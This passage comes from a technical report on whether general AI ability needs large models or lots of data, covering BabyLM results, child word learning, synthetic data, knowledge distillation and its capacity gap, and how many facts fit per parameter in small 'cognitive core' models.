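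The 2026 standings look similar. The model leading the Strict-Small track on 8 September came from Yang, Zhu and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who credit an autonomous AI system with the research behind it (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Its overall score of 42.25 is an average of nine quite different measures, not a percentage. It scored 68.3% on BLiMP, 49.8% on EWoK, and 40.1% on a test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing gives 37.5%. In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest EWoK score at the time of writing, 59.5%, barely above GPT-BERT's result two years earlier. When EWoK came out in 2024, the best open-weight models scored about 80% and people about 95%.

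A shortage of parameters doesn't seem to explain the low scores on EWoK. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model that reuses its layers and has only 12 million parameters. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 35.4 overall, compared with 37.4 for a baseline with 124 million parameters, and both scored close to chance on EWoK. Mueller's group suggests that the training text may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that current designs learn grammar more easily than facts about the world.

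The most serious failure for general capability is in learning new tasks. When Mueller and colleagues gave their baseline models a few examples of a (Super)GLUE task in a prompt, the models often did no better than guessing. Charpentier and colleagues later tried prompts without examples, and concluded that models trained on so little data can't reliably pick up a task from a prompt. Earlier research they cite found that the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 17 to 35 times what 100 million words provide. That is the closest result here to a measured minimum for present methods. Kimi K2 was trained on about three thousand times as much data, and the mechanism is only part of what a model needs to learn most human tasks.

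### What children have besides words

By age twelve, children have developed general ability from no more than about 100 million words, so not every possible learner needs enormous amounts of data. This doesn't show that an existing training method could manage with that amount, and children may have advantages that aren't reflected in the word count.

One objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, assuming 16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes a second. That is more than the text used to train most language models. But much of it is repetitive, and blind children learn language largely without difficulty, as Mueller's group points out. Adding pictures hasn't helped BabyLM models much either. None of the 2024 entries trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and neither did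 the only one in 2025. This may be because the methods for combining images and text are poor, and blind children still hear, touch and move, so a weaker version of the objection still holds.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on possible grammars, because the speech they hear is compatible with too many. A standard example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, they move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary, "is", would say "Is the dog that barking can swim?", a kind of mistake that children rarely make. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children and found that their questions fit a rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary, better than one based on grammatical structure.

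In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed models trained on up to 100 million words and found that they hardly beat chance at forming questions. They conclude that such models have neither refuted nor proved Chomsky's argument. If Chomsky is right, counting the words a child hears leaves out whatever evolution contributed, though Sutskever's example of programming suggests that evolution can't be the whole explanation.

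Children also choose what to attend to, ask questions and get corrected. BabyLM tested this kind of interaction in 2025 by letting a larger model teach a smaller one. In the winning entry, the student continued a story and the teacher scored the result for readability, coherence and creativity. Charpentier's group reports that fewer than a million tokens of this exchange brought gains comparable to training on 100 million tokens, especially in coherent storytelling and keeping track of objects. Entries in the ordinary Strict track still generally did better. The teacher had also learned from far more text than any child hears, so the student's token count understates how much data its training relied on.

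A different explanation is that children get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. Leaving out terms that don't change with age, the odds that a child says a given word grow as

odds ∝ age^κ.

If every hour of listening counted equally, the exponent κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lowest estimate, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For networks trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding exponent, which uses the amount of training data instead of age, stayed around 1.

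Some of the acceleration must come from children's brain growth, better memory and faster processing. Some probably comes from using words they already know to work out new ones. Frank's model describes the growth without separating these causes, and it uses only parents' reports of the words a child says, not those the child understands. But the result makes it less likely that the speech children hear is the explanation, since the networks learned from the same kind of speech. Bazin's group also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children instead of encyclopedia articles.

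### Text written by larger models

Using better data can also reduce the amount needed. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write TinyStories, a collection of stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Each prompt required a few randomly chosen words, which kept the stories varied. Models with under 10 million parameters learned to write several paragraphs of fluent, mostly consistent story, while ordinary models with 125 million parameters often became incoherent within a few words. This saved parameters more than data, because the collection has several hundred million words. The models could do little except tell simple stories.

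Microsoft's phi-1, also from 2023, was a more practical test. It has 1.3 billion parameters and learned programming from about 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered web text and code, plus 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. StarCoder, an open model with twelve times the parameters, solved 34% after training on a trillion tokens. Some of phi-1's lead may have come from training on exercises in much the same format as HumanEval's problems.

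The saving looks smaller once the teacher is included. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-3.5, but if it had GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, generating a billion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training phi-1, which went through its data about eight times, took roughly 4 × 10²⁰. Training GPT-3 took nearly 800 times as much compute as training phi-1, and used hundreds of billions of tokens of human text. One teacher can generate data for many students, so the method can still be efficient, but phi-1 doesn't show that programming ability can arise from 7 billion tokens alone.

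Later phi models trained on much more data. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, some 200 times as many as phi-1 processed. Synthetic text made up about 40% of the mixture. Developers had come to use synthetic text to improve a huge body of data rather than replace it.

BabyLM entrants have also used synthetic text. According to Bazin's group, a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing by a larger model, so its scores don't come purely from 100 million human-written words. Charpentier's group found that synthetic text helped most when entrants mixed it with natural text. In one entry, the best mix was about half synthetic, and results got worse when synthetic text dominated. *Baby Scale* (2026) instead trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. The models'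 grammar improved reasonably well with more data, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text.

### Little data and plenty of compute

A developer who runs out of new text can also spend more compute on the text they already have, most simply by repeating it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes eventually disappears. In BabyLM's 2024 round, models with more training compute tended to score higher, which the organisers attributed partly to many repetitions of the data. After they limited entrants to ten passes, they found no strong relationship between compute and score in the two Strict tracks.

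*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests how far this can go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes eventually make predictions on new text worse, because the model memorises its training data. The researchers fixed this by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because the models make partly different mistakes. This is called ensembling. They estimated that, with enough compute, the combination would match ordinary training on about five times as much text. The finished model need not be large, since a single model trained to imitate the ensemble kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling at an eighth of the size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) adds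 rules for choosing training settings over many passes, and also finds that with ensembles the loss keeps falling as compute grows.

These are gains in prediction, measured on small datasets, and nobody has shown that they would carry over to trillions of tokens. Even if they did, matching Kimi K2 would still take about 3 trillion tokens, or about 20,000 times as many words as a child hears by age twelve.

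## Large models needed to discover abilities but not to run them

Microsoft's phi-1 and Weibo's VibeThinker-3B both learned from the output of stronger models, as did many other capable small models. This suggests that scale is necessary to produce an ability for the first time but not for later models to have it, a position between the two claims that began this report. Gwern held a version of this view in 2020.

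The claim is that the smallest model that can acquire an ability without learning from a more capable system is much larger than the smallest model that can have the ability at all. Small models already do well on many checkable tasks, so the dispute is mostly about whether they could have learned to do so without a more capable system.

### How distillation works

Distillation is older than language models. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces the standard method to work by Bucilă and colleagues in 2006. Geoffrey Hinton's group refined and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

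In the original form, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities:

1. The teacher and the student read the same text.
2. At each position, both assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the difference and leaves the teacher unchanged.

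Before comparing them, the program can soften both sets of probabilities. A network first gives each token a a score z(a), and then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a = e^(z(a)/T) ÷ sum of e^(z(b)/T) over all tokens b

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" 90%, "sofa" 9% and "moon" 1% as the next word. At a temperature of 2 these become 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student gets a clearer signal that "sofa" is a better mistake than "moon". If p is the teacher's softened probability and q is the student's, the loss is

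loss = −T² × sum of p(a) × log q(a) over all tokens a.

Ordinary training uses the same formula with T = 1, but sets p to 1 for the word that came next and to 0 for all the others. The teacher's probabilities contain more information because they also rank the alternatives. Hinton's group found that adding a small term for the correct answer helped. More recent work on language models has found little need for that term or for a temperature other than 1. Apple's researchers got their best students at a temperature of 1, and Mistral got better results with the teacher's probabilities alone.

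The other common form uses written reasoning. The teacher writes out its working and an answer for each problem, the developers discard the solutions with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token. Its loss is

loss = −sum of log P(working and answer | problem),

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole solution. This requires only the teacher's text. Developers can therefore use it when a company keeps its model's probabilities private, and sometimes when the company has forbidden it. It also works when the two models divide text into different tokens.

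In both forms, a student that learns only from text it did not write never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. This is close to reinforcement learning, except that the teacher scores every step instead of a program checking the final answer.

### The same model with and without a teacher

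The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the best-known test of whether a smaller model needs a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. During training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The other learned, without reinforcement learning, to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1.

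| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 32B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher than the copy trained without a teacher on every test, with the largest gaps on AIME and programming. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the second copy's AIME score only to 60.0, so repeated attempts did not make up for the lack of a teacher.

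DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones. It added that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The experiment shows that 32 billion parameters can hold the ability. The copy that scored 47.0 was the same size as the one that scored 72.6, so it scored lower because its training didn't find the better parameter values, not because it lacked capacity.

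It is less clear that R1 succeeded because it was larger. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 21 times as many parameters as the Qwen model but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, these runs took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek-V3 had no advantage in pre-training compute. R1's advantage could come from its base model's total parameter count, better data or better design. A cleaner comparison would use two base models that differ only in size.

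Early in its project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it recommended large models for this kind of research. But it also reports a successful run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after the training, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore improve without a teacher model if it starts with enough relevant skill.

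### Finding an answer and learning from it

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so a problem teaches the model nothing if every attempt at it fails. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a particular difficulty for small models. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls quickly as a problem gets harder for the model:

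| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 16 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Two models might both have room to store a method for solving a problem. If they learn from their own attempts, the one that succeeds 20% of the time will learn the method soon, while the one that succeeds 0.01% of the time will rarely produce a correct solution to learn from. Worked solutions from a teacher remove this obstacle.

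The teacher also provides far more information than checking answers does. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Checking whether an answer is right gives at most one bit, so all those checks provided at most 0.7 MB. A written solution gives the student a target at every token. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, they contained 4 billion targets. Many of those tokens are easy to predict and teach the student little, but the difference is still very large.

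### Whether reinforcement learning has caught up

Later work has closed part of the gap that DeepSeek found. In 2025 ByteDance published two improved reinforcement learning methods, DAPO and VAPO, and tested both on the same Qwen2.5-32B model without a teacher. DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024 and VAPO scored about 60, which cut the distilled copy's lead from almost 26 points to about 12 within months. A large part of the original gap therefore came from the training method, not the size of the model.

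*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the reverse order on three easier sets of mathematics problems, mostly at school level, where the DAPO model averages 93.6% and DeepSeek's distilled copy 91.4%. Both models solve nearly all of these problems, so AIME is a better guide to their ability on hard ones.

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled copy, but expected that doing so would raise its scores substantially. Many developers now combine distillation and reinforcement learning, as Weibo did with VibeThinker-3B. Hardly anyone builds small models without a teacher, so it is hard to say how well the best ones would do without one.

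Very small models still seem to depend heavily on teachers. *SOD* (2026) tested models on problems that require tools. Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation of fixed examples improved a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation helped, especially when training gave less weight to the teacher's feedback after a student's tool call went wrong. With this weighting, a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 69.8% of the performance of its 4-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 58.9% under ordinary on-policy distillation.

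*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) similarly argues that adding a teacher to reinforcement learning can give the student model knowledge and ways of reasoning that it would not learn from rewards for correct answers. In one of its set-ups, the teacher has 8 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so the paper supports the value of teachers but not the claim that they must be large.

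The discovery can even take place in the smaller model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) runs reinforcement learning on a weak model, because attempts are cheaper there, and then transfers the improvement to a stronger one. Copying the weak model directly would also copy its limitations. The method instead compares the weak model before and after its training and rewards the stronger model for each token by

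log(probability after training ÷ probability before training).

The strong model earns a positive reward for tokens that the weak model's training made more likely, and a negative reward for tokens it made less likely. The strong model therefore learns what that training changed without imitating the weak model as a whole. This shows that useful discoveries don't always have to begin in the largest model available, though it doesn't show that a small model could discover everything a large one can.

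### Why training may need spare parameters

A large network may be easier to train than a small one, even if most of its parameters turn out to be unnecessary. Training might therefore need more parameters than the finished model, even when no larger model is used as a teacher.

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, based on the following experiment:

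1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a record of them.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the connections whose weights ended up closest to zero.
4. Return the remaining weights to their recorded starting values.
5. Train this smaller network by itself.

Frankle and Carbin found that on small image-recognition tasks, networks with less than 10–20% of the original weights learned as well as the full network. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and less well. They concluded that a large network contains many possible small ones, a few of which happen to start with values that suit the task. A larger network contains more of these small networks, so it is more likely to include a suitable one.

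If this is right, a small network could have learned the task alone, but nobody would have known which connections and starting values to give it, so the extra parameters were needed only to find them. However, the original experiments used small networks. For larger ones, Frankle and colleagues later had to reset the weights to their values from early in training, not their starting values, so the winning combination was not entirely there at the start.

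*Train Large, Then Compress*, a 2020 study by Zhuohan Li and colleagues, found that larger transformers reached a given error with less total computation than smaller ones. Each training step took more computation, but the larger models needed far fewer steps. They also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed weights or stored them with fewer bits, so a heavily compressed large model did better than a lightly compressed small one. These results concern the best use of a fixed amount of computation and don't show that the small model would have failed with a longer run.

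Mistral, for example, made its small models by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model in stages. At each stage, according to *Ministral 3*, the company removed the layers that seemed to change their input least. It also reduced the number of values that pass between layers, keeping the combinations that varied most, and dropped the least active units inside each layer. Distilling the original into the smaller models took 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion.

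Distillation reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of training tokens, because the teacher must process all the text too. Training the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 18 billion operations per token, while running the 24-billion-parameter teacher takes 48 billion. If Mistral ran the teacher afresh on each token, distillation on a trillion tokens would take as much compute as ordinary training on 3.7 trillion. Pruning also lets the student start from trained weights, so some of Mistral's success may have come from those weights rather than from the teacher's probabilities.

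Compression methods that use less compute can seriously damage a model. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that freeze most of the original weights and train only a small replacement part. The compressed models did well on general tests but badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, solved 59% of the problems when cut to 26 layers, 29% with 24 and 4% with 22.

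These models had far more parameters than the 3-billion-parameter ones that do well on competition mathematics, so parameter count wasn't what limited them. He and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning depends on having enough layers. They also found that another method, narrowing the layers, left the model's internal representations of different words too similar to tell apart. Choosing better starting values for the new parts restored much of the lost reasoning. A small model may thus be large enough for an ability and still lose it because of the method used to shrink the model.

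### A chess network that learned from a search program

A teacher doesn't have to be a large neural network. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without looking ahead. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate the legal moves in each position from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move from the position alone, and played the move with the highest predicted evaluation.

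The chess program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Its rating against other programs was only about 2300, so the higher figure probably overstates its strength. It played well only when both the network and the set of training examples were large enough.

The network's weights stored much of what Stockfish's searches had found, in a form that also worked for positions outside its training data. Producing the examples took about 24 years of processor time, at 50 milliseconds per evaluation. This method required that computation, but the finished network did not have to repeat it.

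This case supports the idea that discovering an ability can take much more computation than storing it, but not that the discoverer needs more parameters. Stockfish, which searches, takes up only tens of megabytes, while DeepMind's network takes up 540 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Although the network doesn't search, it probably uses more computation to evaluate a move than Stockfish did. It reads a position as about 80 tokens, so each move takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

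### When a stronger teacher does not help

A larger teacher often fails to produce a better student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. This suggests that a large teacher is not the main thing a small model lacks. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher.

The most thorough study of this for text prediction is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), in which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Improving the teacher improved the student up to a point, after which it made the student worse. A better teacher's probabilities were harder for the student to match.

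They also found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a larger one with the same loss. Some students did better than their teachers. These results count against the view that a teacher helps because it is large.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute, which is their most important result for the intermediate claim. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the student's training run is shorter than a limit that rises with the student's size. For a single student whose teacher does not exist yet, they recommend training the student directly. In text prediction, then, a teacher can save resources but gives the student nothing it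 could not have learned alone. The study did not cover reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, where a small model may never get a first success to learn from.

During the text-prediction stage of training, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student model learned more from a 24-billion-parameter teacher than from Mistral Medium 3, a larger and stronger model. In later training on instructions, Mistral Medium 3 was the better teacher.

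The evidence is less settled for written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which small student models learned more from a weaker teacher's short solutions than from a stronger teacher's long ones. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated such experiments and also tested the students before distillation. Most of the students did worse on five mathematics tests after distillation than before it. They had already been trained to follow instructions and were probably good at this kind of problem, so the original experiments had mainly measured which teacher did less harm.

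Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which the students were far behind the teachers, and trained each teacher's students on every problem that teacher had solved. Distillation now usually helped. They still saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked when they compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared short and long solutions. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so provided more examples, not because its explanations were better. Most of the results come from single runs on small tests, so the result for any one task could easily change.

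Even a suitable teacher may pass on only part of its ability. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.8-billion-parameter student and tested both on 27 difficult language tasks. The student's average score rose from 17.8% to 23.1% when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, and to 24.4% when the training text also included written reasoning. The teacher scored 47.4%, so distillation closed less than a quarter of the gap.

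*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 study by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style without its ability. The study concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating ChatGPT.

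DeepSeek's distilled models show that this conclusion was too general. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test counts only correct answers, so style can't explain the difference. These students had better base models than the earlier ones, and their training examples included long worked solutions. But the same 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. The 2023 warning still seems right for knowledge that is in neither the student nor its training examples.

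### Whether the dependence is logical or historical

A small model could in principle be made without a large teacher. A finished model is a list of numbers, and any process that produced the same numbers would produce the same abilities. Levin search would eventually find those numbers, though not in any realistic amount of time. The claim that large models are needed to discover abilities is therefore useful only if it means that no feasible method can find the numbers without first building a much larger model.

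We can't tell from history alone whether large models were needed to discover the abilities that small models now have. Companies trained large models first because they wanted the best possible results, and once those models existed, training small models on their outputs was the cheapest way to make good small ones. Companies would have done this even if small models could have gained the same abilities without large ones.

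Models that have had no teacher are also becoming hard to find. Alibaba used earlier models to write part of the training text for Qwen 3, and the web now contains much text written by language models. For its experiment with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek chose a base model from August 2024, the month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, so that the base model could not have learned from a reasoning model's solutions.

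A good test would start with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 2020. One copy would learn from a large teacher model trained on the same text. The other would use reinforcement learning without a teacher, with all the compute used to create the teacher added to its own share. Researchers would compare the two on several kinds of new problems, including some whose answers a program can't easily check.

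The second copy would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce an attempt of 40,000 tokens and learn from it. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 would therefore be enough for more than 3 billion attempts, over 600 times as many as R1-Zero made. With about 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 16, a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. A problem that it solves once in a billion attempts would almost certainly remain unsolved, unless practice on easier problems first made success more likely.

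If the copy without a teacher caught up, the dependence on large models would come from cost and habit, at least for those tasks. If it stopped improving far below the other copy, the claim would be much better supported than it is now, although a better method of exploration might still change the result. A third copy could learn from a teacher of its own size that had trained for much longer. If this third copy did as well as the student of the large model, creating the ability would require a lot of compute but not many parameters.

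## A small reasoning model that looks up its facts

A distilled model still has to store the facts it needs. Andrej Karpathy proposes a "cognitive core", a small model that keeps the ability to solve problems but looks up most facts in an external store. If this works, general capability doesn't require many parameters, though it might still require a lot of stored knowledge outside the model.

### Karpathy's proposal

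Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates Karpathy's best-known post on the idea to 27 June 2025. In it he described "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would run all the time on a personal computer. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Cognitive Core* (2026), he wanted the model to handle images and sound as well as text, think longer when a task needs it, use tools to make up for what it doesn't store, and send uncertain work to larger models in the cloud.

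Karpathy explained his reasons to Patel that October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Text prediction teaches a model many facts and also general procedures, such as how to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Karpathy wants to keep the procedures. He thinks current models are large mainly because their training data is bad. A random web document is more likely to be stock symbols and junk than a newspaper article, and a model needs many parameters to compress all that data. Most of that compression, he said, is "memory work instead of cognitive work".

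He also suspects that memorised facts make models reason worse. People memorise poorly, so they have to look for general patterns, but a language model can sometimes recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. While he was writing an unusual program, coding models kept trying to replace his method with the standard one, which was common in their training data from the web.

Karpathy guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters. Patel asked why it wouldn't be far smaller, given how quickly small models had improved. Karpathy offered no calculation, but replied that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He expected such a model to be a productive conversation partner in 20 years.

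In June 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman described a similar ideal: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every imaginable tool. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* reports his view that it wouldn't matter whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge. He added that OpenAI was not about to release such a model, according to BigDATAwire (2025).

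The proposal depends on three premises:

- Separability: a model can have the ability to solve problems without most of the facts that usually come with it.
- Room: facts take up most of the parameters in a large model.
- Replacement: a model can do about as well with facts it looks up as with facts in its weights.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. They then trained models on short biographies of these people. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out and had to store them. One person's details amount to

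log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits,

where the numbers are the possible values of each detail. From the accuracy of a trained model's predictions, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is enough for about 125 million of these people, leaving out their names.

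A model stored 2 bits per parameter only if training presented each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording. With 100 presentations, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models rounded to 4 bits are popular on home computers. By these figures, a 3-billion-parameter model at 8 bits holds more facts than a 6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although both take up 3 GB of memory. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method, though, and a better one might lose less.

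Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.8 bits per parameter for very small networks that had to memorise random labels. Capacity therefore depends on what the model stores and how it is trained.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 3 billion parameters |
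|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 750 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 375 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 260 MB |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1,350 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 290 MB |

The world contains more facts than a small model can store. Li cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li give a much lower estimate for ordinary reference works. They think English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. This is a belief rather than a measurement, and it assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

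Their experiments also support Karpathy's complaint about web text. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact was presented 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each was presented 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold loss.

It is plausible that facts take up most of a real model's capacity, but nobody has tested this directly. The 2-bit figure comes from models that had almost nothing to learn except facts. Li's theory divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but he doesn't measure the shares.

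### Whether recall has improved along with reasoning

If facts and reasoning make different demands on a model, one could improve without the other. Li found that recall of obscure facts has hardly improved among models of a given size. He also used developers' published scores for open-weight models to estimate how quickly results on four common tests had risen at a fixed number of parameters.

| Test | What it contains | Models | Points gained per month |
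|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions from many academic subjects | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

A model of fixed size would have gained about 24 points on GPQA-Diamond in a year and almost nothing on SimpleQA. Some of the GPQA-Diamond gain may come from test questions that leaked into training data, and the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. But the difference is large and agrees with Li's own tests, so better reasoning does not seem to require storing more facts. These results don't show whether a model could reason equally well with far fewer facts than today's small models have, because none of the models had its facts removed.

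Extra thinking time can't replace missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning raised recall by 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains on moderately obscure facts and no gain on the most obscure ones. Reasoning apparently helps a model find facts it has already stored.

### Whether facts and reasoning come apart

Researchers can test whether reasoning is separable from memorised facts by removing memorised material from a trained model. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, looked for the parts of a model's weights that mattered to only a few training examples, and deleted them. The model lost about 97% of its ability to recite training text, but its scores on logical reasoning barely changed. It could still answer factual questions when the answer was in the prompt,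 as a small model that looks up its facts would have to do.

However, the deletion also reduced arithmetic performance to about two thirds of its original level. The model had apparently stored many sums much as it stored facts. A calculator could replace the stored sums, but other skills may depend on memorised material that is harder to replace.

Another way is to give the model a separate place for facts from the start. DeepSeek's Engram, which Xin Cheng and colleagues described in January 2026, adds a very large table to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. It works as follows:

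1. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers in the table.
2. The model fetches the learned numbers in those rows, which takes almost no computation.
3. It compares them with the rest of the text and reduces their influence if they don't fit.
4. It adds the result to its own calculations and continues as usual.

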